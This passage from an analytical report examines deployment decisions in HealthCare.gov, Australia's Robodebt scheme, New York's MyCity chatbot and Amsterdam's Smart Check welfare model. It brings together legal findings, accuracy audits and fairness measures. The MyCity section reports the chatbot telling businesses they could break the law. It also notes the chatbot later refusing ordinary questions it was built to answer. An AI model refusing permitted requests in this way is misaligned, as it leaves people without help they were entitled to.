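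HealthCare.gov recovered within two months and later enrolled millions of people. Its defenders could argue that the launch exposed faults more months of private testing might have missed. The public failure also brought in engineers and got the attention of senior officials, which 18 written warnings had not done.

But launching to everyone made the faults harder to find. So many people were stuck at the account stage that developers could not get past it to see the bigger problems in the marketplace. They would probably have learned more in the first week from a launch in two or three states with monitoring in place. The argument about attention is stronger, since CMS might never have received that help without a crisis. A gate could have had the same effect if failing it in July had required CMS to bring in outside engineers.

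The recovery was also less complete than it looked from the website. In February 2014, about 2.6 million of the 2.9 million cases in which an applicant's details did not match government records were still unresolved. CMS was still moving insurers from manual to automated payment calculations in 2016. An AI tool's wrong answers might take longer to notice than the site's failure, which was obvious within hours.

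A short delay would have done applicants little harm, because even those who enrolled on 1 October could not be covered before January. It would mostly have hurt officials, through embarrassment and political attacks. A long delay would have been riskier for applicants. The original deadline for January coverage was 15 December, so opening on 1 December would have left them only two weeks to apply, and anyone who missed the deadline would have waited longer for insurance.

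Applicants lost hours to the failure, and some gave up. Taxpayers paid for the repairs because CMS had agreed to cover CGI Federal's allowable costs, including those of correcting defects. The cost of developing the marketplace rose from $56 million to more than $209 million by February 2014, partly because of new requirements, according to Nextgov's *GAO blasts planning, oversight and cost overruns for HealthCare.gov* (2014). CGI Federal lost its role on the project, but GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that CMS had paid the company $12.5 million in fees and withheld only about $267,000.

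## Australia's Robodebt: a pilot that raised real debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which Australia's government used an unreliable calculation to claim back welfare payments from hundreds of thousands of people. It began in 2015 and relied on that calculation until November 2019. Its computers only compared two sets of records and applied fixed rules, so it was not an AI system. Its errors were harder to notice than HealthCare.gov's failure, which was visible within hours, because a wrong Robodebt letter looked the same as a correct one.

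The Department of Human Services ran the scheme through Centrelink, the programme that pays benefits, while the Department of Social Services handled policy and legislation. The main account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's report, and Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes later chapters.

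### How averaging turned honest claims into debts

Centrelink calculates many benefits each fortnight. Recipients report what they earned for that fortnight, and their benefit falls once earnings pass a set amount. Employers, however, give the tax office one total for a period of employment, which may be a full year.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total. She spends the other 13 fortnights of the year out of work and on benefit, and correctly reports no earnings for them. If her employer lists the whole year as her period of employment, averaging spreads the A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. She now appears to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming, and the department asks her to repay the benefit she would have lost by earning that much. Averaging also understates her income by A$1,000 in each fortnight she worked, but this doesn't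 reduce the debt because she claimed nothing then.

With accurate dates, averaging would have put her A$2,000 in the right fortnights and produced no debt. But employers had little reason to be exact, because dates rarely affect a year's tax. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, gives the example of a student who works for two weeks in each holiday. The employer may report one unbroken job from the first day to the last. Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. It is correct for someone who earns the same amount in every fortnight of the reported period, but many people on benefits don't have such steady work.

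### Nineteen months from proposal to full scale

Centrelink had compared its records with the tax office's since 2004. This produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 with the highest risk. In each case, a compliance officer checked the file and asked the person for payslips. If that failed, the officer used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Internal rules allowed averaging only after staff had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual income.

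In February 2015 officials proposed to review 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years. Ministers expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from these reviews. The savings depended on handling most cases without staff. The tax office's figure would become the main evidence, recipients would have to disprove it, and the department would stop checking with employers.

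| Stage | Number | What staff still did | Were the debts real? | What officials measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2015 | 2,600 people, in two phases | Took calls and calculated debts, using tax office figures if nobody replied | Yes | Share of cases ending in a debt, average debt, replies, appeals |
| Manual programme, from July 2015 | 100,000 cases | The same, without contacting employers | Yes | Reviews completed and money saved |
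| Limited online release, July 2016 | About 1,000 cases | Dealt with cases the system could not process | Yes | Reviews completed and money saved |
| Full online release, from September 2016 | 20,000 letters a week | The same as in the limited release | Yes | Reviews completed and money saved |

The department did not have to show that one stage worked before starting the next. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the whole measure on 25 March 2015, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), and a project board inside the department then oversaw the work. The Royal Commission puts the start of the pilot in April, which contradicts Glenn's account that the pilot came before the government's approval. The pilot's final report is dated 25 August, eight weeks after the manual programme had started on 100,000 cases. The department launched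 the full online system without properly evaluating the pilot or the manual programme.

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* dates Robodebt from July 2015, which leaves out the pilot. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, guidance for staff of the agency that replaced the department, counts from the pilot. The earlier date is better because the pilot was a live deployment from its first letter. People in it received real debts, and some appealed.

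Human checks weakened between the pilot and full scale. In the manual programme, everyone who answered the letter spoke to a compliance officer, who could hear their explanation and enter the right figures. The online system replaced that conversation with a series of screens, which officials planned to test with users in 2017, after the launch. Officials also deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

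The cases also changed. The manual programme had taken the discrepancies with the highest remaining risk, while the online system took the rest, including many less likely to involve a debt. The department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, compared with 20,000 a year under the old process. Earlier results therefore could not show how the online system would perform. An agency that removes a human check after a pilot should treat the changed system as a new one and test it again without that check.

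The limited release in July 2016 could have served as that test. It used the actual online system, and the department delayed full release from July to September, but problems remained when the full release went ahead. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name appeared in two forms.

### A pilot that counted money

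In the pilot, 69.6% of cases ended in a debt, and the average debt was A$2,546. These figures included a debt as soon as the department raised it, whether or not the person owed the money. When averaging overstated a debt, the expected saving rose, so errors could make the pilot look more successful to officials who wanted savings.

The response rate should also have stopped the project. Only 40% of people contacted the department after the first letter, leaving the department to use averaging for the other 60%. The Royal Commission called this "alarming" because 60% of the planned reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Half of those who did make contact went ahead with the tax office's figures. If the department averaged those too, it would be using averaging for 80% of people. By 27 January 2017, the department had, by its own count, used averaging to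 raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online system.

Only 45 people appealed, about 2%, which was below the usual rate. By the time of the pilot's final report, reviewers had decided eight of these appeals and changed the debt in seven. Most of the corrections were small, and eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the results were a good reason to check debts that nobody had appealed. People who never received a letter, or could not work out how the department had reached its figure, were unlikely to appeal.

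In 2017 some commentators said the scheme had an error rate of about 20%, the share of people asked about a discrepancy who turned out to have no debt. Glenn rejected the label because asking about a discrepancy is reasonable and because the old process had produced similar rates, between 17% and 26%. He was right about the 20%, but the figure doesn't cover errors among the other 80%, many of whom had debts only because averaging had filled a gap. The unchanged rate was also a reason for suspicion, since the online system took in weaker cases and more of them should have ended without a debt.

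The department could have checked how accurate the debts were without risk to anyone. Its staff had spent years collecting payslips and payroll records for earlier reviews. They could have taken a few hundred of those closed files, recalculated each debt by averaging, and counted how often the result differed from the original. They could also have asked employers for the payroll records of a random sample of people who had not answered the pilot letters. But the department told Glenn that it had not modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low.

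Six complaints that Glenn describes in detail show how large the errors could be. The department first demanded a total of A$20,597 from these six people. After staff looked at actual earnings, the total fell to A$1,717, and two of the six owed nothing. People are more likely to complain about large errors, so these cases cannot be used to estimate the error rate for the whole scheme. Glenn recommended that the department check a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had never replied.

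### Why accuracy could not make it lawful

Testing the debts against payroll records could have shown that many were wrong, but it could not have shown that the scheme was legal. The Social Security Act 1991 ties entitlement to the income a person actually had in each fortnight. Even if averaging had produced the right debt in 95 of every 100 cases, the department could not have told from the averages which 95 were right, so it would have lacked the evidence to demand money in any of them.

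The same problem affected the 10% "recovery fee" that the system added to many debts. An average cannot establish the grounds for this fee, which the law allowed only if a person had failed to provide information, or had knowingly or recklessly misreported income, without a reasonable excuse.

Lawyers inside the government raised the problem before the pilot began. The table follows the Royal Commission's account of their advice.

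| Date | Who advised | Advice on averaging | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers, Department of Social Services | It might not be consistent with the legislation | A February 2015 briefing told ministers that the law would need to change |
| Early 2017 | An in-house lawyer in the same department | It was open to the department "as a last resort" | The department gave this advice to the Ombudsman |
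| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm, in draft | It was not permissible | Officials neither had the draft completed nor acted on it |
| March 2019 | Australian Government Solicitor lawyers | It could not prove the debt of a woman who was suing the government | The department recalculated her debt as zero and sought further advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer | It could not prove a debt without evidence of steady income over exactly matching dates | The government settled a second case and stopped raising debts on averages alone |

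On 20 February 2015 Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the briefing and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary change in the law. By 3 March, less than two weeks later, the draft proposal for Cabinet no longer reflected the 2014 advice and said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that income would be assessed in the same way as before. Officials had not redesigned the scheme to remove the legal problem. A change in the law would have had to alter the terms of people's benefits years after they had received them, and the Royal Commission was certain that this would have met opposition in parliament.

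Legal authority therefore needs its own go/no-go criterion, which good test results cannot outweigh. A lawyer outside the project should state in writing whether the launch would be lawful, after seeing the exact calculation and the letters the agency will send. If it would not be, the agency must change the system or persuade parliament to change the law. The agency should ask the lawyer again whenever the design changes, because a practice that is lawful as a rare exception may be unlawful as the default.

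The 2017 legal advice did support averaging, but it cited no legislation or case law. A launch gate could require a more senior and independent opinion whenever advice conflicts, and the government could have asked the Solicitor-General in 2015 instead of 2019. The Royal Commission recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law to operate lawfully, and that any legal advice on the point go to Cabinet ministers with the proposal. It also recommended that officials finish draft advice within three months or record why they have not.

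### Warnings that changed single cases

Some of the first warnings came from staff. In 2014, Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, expressed reservations about the lack of testing (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people. The Canberra Times reports that nobody heeded her before she retired in 2017. Senior managers pressed for completed reviews and savings, and left staff concerns out of their briefings to the minister throughout 2016.

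By December 2016 newspapers were reporting on many people whose debts were demonstrably wrong, some of whom had first heard of the debts from debt collectors. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, to explain why averaging gave wrong answers. In January 2017 a Centrelink worker told a journalist that staff had predicted incorrect debts. Tudge dictated a reply in less than 15 minutes that did not address the point. The department publicly called the worker's claims incorrect while introducing a manual check that partly confirmed them. The Royal Commission found that Tudge knew the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices.

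Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge government decisions, cancelled some debts because an average alone could not prove what someone had earned. The department recalculated those debts as the tribunal directed, but it neither appealed the decisions nor stopped averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn of them.

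The Ombudsman's investigation in early 2017 was probably the best chance to stop Robodebt. Glenn's report criticised the letters, the website and the burden on people who had to find years-old payslips. It recommended a full evaluation before any expansion, but it also concluded that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available" to the department. That qualification mattered because, for most people in the system, the available information was an average. The report did not raise the question of legal authority.

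Officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. The Department of Social Services first supplied only the favourable 2017 advice. When the Ombudsman's staff pressed for earlier advice, the department handed over the 2014 advice but falsely explained that the scheme had since changed. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. The office raised the legal question again in 2018, but the Department of Human Services persuaded the office to leave it out of its 2019 follow-up report.

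The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), waited for the Ombudsman to finish before starting its own assessment in December 2017. The department told the OAIC that it held no data on how often averaging determined a debt, although it had produced such figures in January. The OAIC's *Handling of personal information Department of Human Services PAYG data matching program* (2019) warned that averaging could miscalculate the debts of casual workers. The report came out on 30 September, the same month the Solicitor-General gave his advice.

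None of these people or bodies could order the scheme to stop. Staff could report a fault to their managers, a tribunal member could cancel one debt, and the Ombudsman could make recommendations. Only ministers, senior officials and, in the end, the Federal Court could stop it. Cases were slow to reach the court, and the department could try to end one by reducing the person's debt to zero, as it did in March 2019. In November 2019 the court declared in a second case, Amato, that averaged income could not establish a debt.

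### Four-fifths of the reviews came after the warnings

The department paused the online system in January 2017 and made it easier to use. The system then continued under new names, still averaging the income of people who did not reply. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews in the first online version and 928,751 in its two successors. About 81% of the online reviews therefore happened after the faults had become public.

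In 2020 the government agreed to refund every debt it had raised wholly or partly by averaging, and to cancel any that were still unpaid. It returned A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's final report, gives similar figures of A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, 381,000 of whom were pressed to repay almost A$752 million. The committee includes the repaid money in the larger sum, so adding the two would count it twice.

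The government settled a class action by recipients in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. Its own lawyers had told it in May that its defence to one of the main claims was bound to fail. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them, and it found that these deaths had not led either department to review the scheme as a whole.

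### Who was to blame

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. The NACC questioned all six, heard from more than 40 witnesses in total, and published its findings in March 2026. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

Mark Withnell was the Human Services manager in charge of checking that payments were correct. The Royal Commission found that he knew the scheme relied on averaging and knew of the legal advice against it, yet did nothing to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed. The anti-corruption body separately found that he had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared.

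Both bodies found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, misled the Ombudsman in 2017. According to the Royal Commission, she did not mention the 2014 advice at a meeting in January and knew that the department's later explanation of it was false.

They differ over Catherine Halbert, from the same department. The Royal Commission found that she had knowingly engaged in conduct that was intended to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect, but the anti-corruption body found no corrupt conduct. The Royal Commission also criticised Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at Human Services, for failing to warn its executives about the weakness of the 2017 advice because she knew they did not want to hear it. The anti-corruption body found no corrupt conduct by Musolino, Morrison or Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services.

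The two bodies had different tasks, which may explain much of the difference between their findings. The Royal Commission had to explain how the scheme began and why it lasted, so it could criticise officials for the effects of their actions. The anti-corruption body had to decide whether each person's conduct met a legal definition of corruption. It applied the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, but followed court rulings that require stronger evidence for more serious allegations. An official could therefore have given poor advice without acting corruptly. The different tasks may not fully explain the disagreement over Halbert, because the Royal Commission had said that she acted knowingly.

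The anti-corruption body did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt and could not have admitted some of the most important statements made during the investigation. The body made no new recommendations, because the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's reforms to budget proposals and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

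## New York's MyCity chatbot: more than two years as a pilot

The MyCity chatbot answered questions about running a business in New York City from autumn 2023 until early 2026, and the city called it a pilot or a beta throughout. Unlike Phoenix, HealthCare.gov and Robodebt, it was an AI system. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, wrote a new answer to each question. The chatbot could give business owners false information about the law, though it could not refuse anyone a payment or raise a debt.

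### The promise of accurate answers

Mayor Eric Adams launched the chatbot on 16 October 2023 as part of MyCity Business, a section of the city's official website. The press release, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023), called it a pilot and promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages, including advice on avoiding violations and fines. It also announced that the city would develop a framework for evaluating AI tools, so the chatbot opened to the public before that framework existed.

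At the launch event, Adams said that the chatbot would give "accurate and correct information" because it could draw only on pages the city knew to be right (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2023). Restricting the sources keeps out false claims from the wider internet, but a model can still draw a false conclusion from a correct page. Wilkins's *Fight City Hall* quotes an answer that began with official information about reporting tips and then told employers they could keep some of their workers' tips, which is illegal.

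Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, said at the same event that the city had used the business community "to make sure that it was right". One business owner described taking part in usability testing. That kind of testing shows whether people can find their way around a site, but it would not reliably catch legal errors, because business owners may not know the law themselves.

### What the journalists asked

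In March 2024 The Markup, a non-profit news outlet, tested the chatbot with questions a business owner or landlord might ask and compared the answers with the law. It published the results on 29 March with two local newsrooms, The City and Documented, and later reposted them as *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026). Other outlets ran their own tests over the following week. The minimum wage error below comes from a Reuters story carried by 21st Century Chronicle.

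| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage | The Markup |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a 2020 city law | The Markup |
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or their family lives | The Markup |
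| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not after the tenant has lived there for 30 days | Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC, to The Markup |
| What is the minimum wage? | $15 an hour | $16 from 2024 | 21st Century Chronicle |

The city's own website had the correct answer on housing vouchers, which help poorer tenants pay their rent. Quartz found a page there stating that discrimination based on lawful source of income had been illegal since 2008.

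The chatbot gave different answers to the same question. It correctly told one reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten of The Markup's staff asked the same question, it gave all ten the wrong answer. A tester who asked only once might have recorded a pass. The journalists found that the chatbot was unreliable on basic points of law, but because they chose their questions to probe important rules, their results can't be used to estimate what share of all its answers were wrong.

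### "It's a pilot"

The city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), which managed the technology, responded that the chatbot was a "clearly marked pilot beta product" and had already given thousands of people accurate answers, according to Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024). Four days after the investigation appeared, Adams told reporters that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but would stay online, and his chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, added, "It's a pilot."

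The three questions from the benefits office example show why that answer was inadequate:

- **Did the output reach real people?** Yes, from the first visitor. Shibu (2024) described the chatbot as "still in beta but widely available".
- **Did it change what happened to them?** It could, whenever someone followed the advice. No member of staff checked an answer before the user read it.
- **Could the city undo the effect?** Usually not. Fraser told the city council that OTI did not collect information identifying users, according to citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). This protected their privacy, but it also meant that the city could not contact people who had received a wrong answer.

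The chatbot was therefore a live deployment from October 2023. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation later took a similar view of such tools in general. It issued guidance telling agencies to treat any tool that creates information for the public as having a "material public impact", according to its *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025).

### Could only live use have exposed the errors?

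Adams argued that developers should test a tool as much as they can and then release it, because real use will always teach them something new. "You can't stay in the lab forever," he said, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2024). He welcomed the journalists' findings as the kind of discovery a public release makes possible, and promised to fix the problems.

This is partly right, because members of the public phrase questions in ways that testers do not expect, and small differences could change this chatbot's answers. When city auditors tried it in 2025, they got no useful answer when they asked about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but got a detailed one when they wrote "5 year old kid". Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response.

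But ordinary wording was enough to produce the worst errors. A tester with a list of the city's main business rules could have asked about tips, cash and the minimum wage before the launch. The city also had many real questions from 311, its telephone information line. Fraser said over 70% of calls to 311 were requests for information. Staff could have put some of those questions to the chatbot privately and asked specialists to mark the answers. People may phrase questions differently when typing than on the telephone, so a small release to invited business owners, like Britain's for GOV.UK Chat, would still have been useful.

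Public use is also a slow way to find legal errors, because people who ask about a rule usually don't know the answer. A shopkeeper who is wrongly told that she can refuse cash has little reason to click "thumbs down". Some users noticed mistakes, and one business owner reported inaccuracies to the NYC Hospitality Alliance, a restaurant and bar association. But the Department of Small Business Services received only 16 questions or complaints about the entire business site in 2024, according to New York City's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022*. The journalists found the errors by comparing answers with the law, which the city could have done itself.

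Adams compared the chatbot with self-driving cars, which the city was also preparing to test. A test car can carry a trained driver who takes over when it makes a mistake, but business owners were using the chatbot alone. Adams also accepted that real use might reveal enough problems to justify taking a tool down. The city had not said which problems would justify that, so he could treat every failure as something to fix.

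Critics objected most strongly to the city running this experiment on an official website. Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* that Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible". Jevin West of the University of Washington said that people give government "a different level of trust". Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, had made nearly the same point while praising the chatbot at a panel that month. He said the city could not risk losing the public's trust "even one time", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*.

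The critics' argument is stronger than Adams's for questions about legal duties. People go to a city website to find out what the city requires, and The Markup found that the city promised "official NYC Business information" on the chatbot's page. The same model tested on a university's website would have carried less authority.

### What the disclaimers did

The chatbot's page had always included a small note that it might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". After the investigation, the city added a more prominent warning that the chatbot was a beta product and that users should check its answers against the links provided and not treat them as legal or professional advice. The chatbot then answered yes when The Markup asked whether it could be used for professional business advice.

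A disclaimer reduces harm if it leads people to check the answer or ask someone else. Checking the chatbot's answers was difficult because it often supplied no links. Checking also defeated much of the chatbot's purpose, since Kim had promised "no more Googling" and no more visits to multiple sites. A user who looked up every answer would have finished sooner by starting with the web pages. The city could have measured whether users opened the links after reading an answer, but it does not appear to have published figures on this.

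Without evidence that users checked the chatbot's answers, the disclaimer mainly moved responsibility from the city to them. Deputy Mayor Maria Torres-Springer cited the disclaimer when reporters asked about answers that could get people into trouble. It also did nothing for workers who lost tips or tenants whom a landlord turned away, because they had never seen the page.

The city also limited the questions the chatbot would answer. This probably prevented some harm, since people are more likely to look elsewhere after a refusal than after a confident wrong answer. But it made the chatbot less useful. By summer 2025 it was refusing some questions about rubbish collection and business licences, which it was meant to answer.

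A business owner who acted on the chatbot's wrong advice would have had few remedies. They could have corrected the practice, repaid any tips they had taken and asked the enforcing agency for leniency, preferably with a screenshot of the answer. Courts are generally reluctant to excuse people from a legal duty because an official source misinformed them, and the chatbot's disclaimer would have further weakened the owner's case.

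Air Canada had to refund a customer after its chatbot misstated the airline's refund policy. That case is only a partial guide, because an airline can honour a mistaken promise with its own money, while New York could not honour its chatbot's advice on tips without taking money from workers. There is no public record of anyone losing out by following the New York chatbot's advice, though such cases would be hard to find because its users were anonymous.

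### Twenty-two more months

OTI tried to improve the chatbot by adjusting the model's instructions in April 2024 and moving to newer OpenAI models in May and June. In August, ten months after the launch, it added a system for classifying questions and more detailed performance measures. But when a council member asked about accuracy and testing that October, OTI's witness could give only limited information and referred to another team, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024).

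In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot from business questions to general city services, using material from 311. More people would rely on the answers, and the subjects now included benefits and childcare, so this was a natural point for a deployment gate. The city has not published evidence that it used one.

The most detailed assessment is the *Audit Report* (2025) on the MyCity system by the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog. The auditors still got inconsistent answers. When they asked whether a restaurant could leave its rubbish five feet from its property line, the chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer to the same question.

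OTI responded that the chatbot was consistently more than 95% accurate. The auditors objected that OTI had calculated this from the number of exchanges it had recorded, which was fewer than the questions people had asked. Using all the questions, they put accuracy for August 2025 at 84.8% to 92.7%. Users asked about 1,100 questions a month that summer, so roughly 80 to 170 a month would not have received an accurate answer.

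The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August, 50 (71%) gave it a thumbs down. OTI preferred a figure of about 2.25%, which is close to those 50 divided by all 2,200 questions. That calculation counts everyone who did not respond as satisfied. The 71% may overstate dissatisfaction, since annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating. Neither figure measures accuracy, because a user can be pleased with a wrong answer.

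### The missing gate

Little evidence has emerged of the decisions that should have come before the launch. OTI gave the auditors a one-page summary of the 2023 testing, but the summary was too brief to show whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. OTI said it reviewed responses weekly and already ran red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Its full reply, which the New York City Comptroller (2025) published with the audit, gives no accuracy level at which OTI would have withdrawn the chatbot.

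Even after two years and a major expansion, the city does not appear to have published an accuracy threshold, an end date for the pilot or a date for deciding whether to keep the chatbot. In December 2025 it said the chatbot was still in beta because OTI "continues to assess" it, and officials told the auditors that they had no plans to move it out of beta.

There is no public record that one named person had the duty to switch the chatbot off. OTI managed the technology and the Department of Small Business Services supported the business content, so either could have treated a wrong legal answer as partly the other's problem.

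The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to shut down the chatbot while looking for savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap, which the NYC Mayor's Office set out on 28 January in *Mayor Mamdani Details “Adams Budget Crisis”* (2026). The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he called it "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. He acknowledged that the saving, about 0.004% of the gap, could not close it. A member of his transition team had seen the news coverage and suggested the chatbot as a possible cut.

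Poor answers therefore contributed to the closure indirectly, through press reports, an election and a budget crisis. If Adams had still been mayor, or the city had had money to spare, the chatbot might have stayed online with the same error rate. A working gate would have required the city to decide whether to keep the chatbot online based only on the quality of its answers.

By 4 February, about a week after the mayor's announcement, the city had taken the chatbot down and replaced it with a notice that the "beta test has ended", directing visitors to NYC.gov. The original web pages and the 311 line were still available as a fallback. They had also been available in April 2024, so Adams could have suspended the chatbot then while his staff repaired it.

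## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a welfare model tested and then stopped

Smart Check was an AI model that the city of Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. The city began designing it in 2019, ran it on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023 and dropped it that November because officials could not rule out that it discriminated. Amsterdam stated its goals before the pilot and stopped when the model missed them, whereas New York never said what would make it withdraw its chatbot.

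The city gave its code and test results to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their main article is available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the calculations. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and sent them the totals. Although the overall results were similar, the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier figures, so small differences between groups deserve some caution.

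### The job the model was meant to do

A caseworker checks each welfare application in Amsterdam and passes any that look wrong to the city's enforcement staff, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home unannounced. The applicant may wait longer for money as a result. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, gave the reporters figures showing that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of cases, so among 1,000 applicants roughly 70 would be investigated, and more than 35 of those investigations would find no wrongdoing.

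Smart Check was designed to take over the caseworker's first screening. It predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", meaning likely to contain a significant error, fraudulent or not. It used 15 pieces of information, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The model gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see which details raised the score.

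The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them ending in refusal. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. People who receive too much benefit must repay it, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing such debts as the main aim.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose research group the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to flag that group more often. The training cases were also unusual because they involved people the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was applied partly subjectively.

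### Four measures of fairness

A model can treat nationalities differently even if nationality isn't one of its inputs, so the city compared how often the model wrongly flagged people in each group. There are several ways to make this comparison, and they can give opposite results.

The table applies four measures to two invented groups of 100 applicants each and to the first version of Smart Check, for which the figures come from Lighthouse Reports. In group A, 50 applications need investigation. The model flags 30 of those and wrongly flags 10 of the other 50. In group B, 60 need investigation. The model flags 40 of those and wrongly flags 10 of the other 40.

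| Measure | What it calculates | Group A | Group B | Smart Check, Dutch | Smart Check, non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Everyone flagged, as a share of the group | 40% | 50% | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | People wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 10% | 10% | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 20% | 25% | 25.9% | 43.9% |
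| False discovery rate | People wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 25% | 20% | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The invented model is fair by false positive share but unfair by the other three measures, and no adjustment could make it fair by all four. False positive share is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group, while false positive rate divides that number by only the people who needed no investigation. If the proportion of people who need no investigation differs between groups, the two measures cannot both be equal across the groups unless the model wrongly flags nobody.

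Amsterdam chose false positive share because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure focused too much on the model's efficiency. The choice was reasonable, but it affected how serious the problem looked. By the city's measure, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. By false positive rate, it was 70% more likely to do so, and by false discovery rate, Dutch applicants were worse off. A go/no-go criterion for fairness therefore has to specify both the measure and the permitted gap.

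### The first test and the repair

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications submitted between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so this was an offline test. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

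The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. Their bias was the opposite of the model's, as they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The team then tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Among cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. It did the opposite among the remaining cases. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a faulty application, so the model was less likely to pick up on details associated with nationality. After retraining, the false positive shares of the two groups were almost the same. In internal tests, the model's accuracy was also 20% above that of caseworkers.

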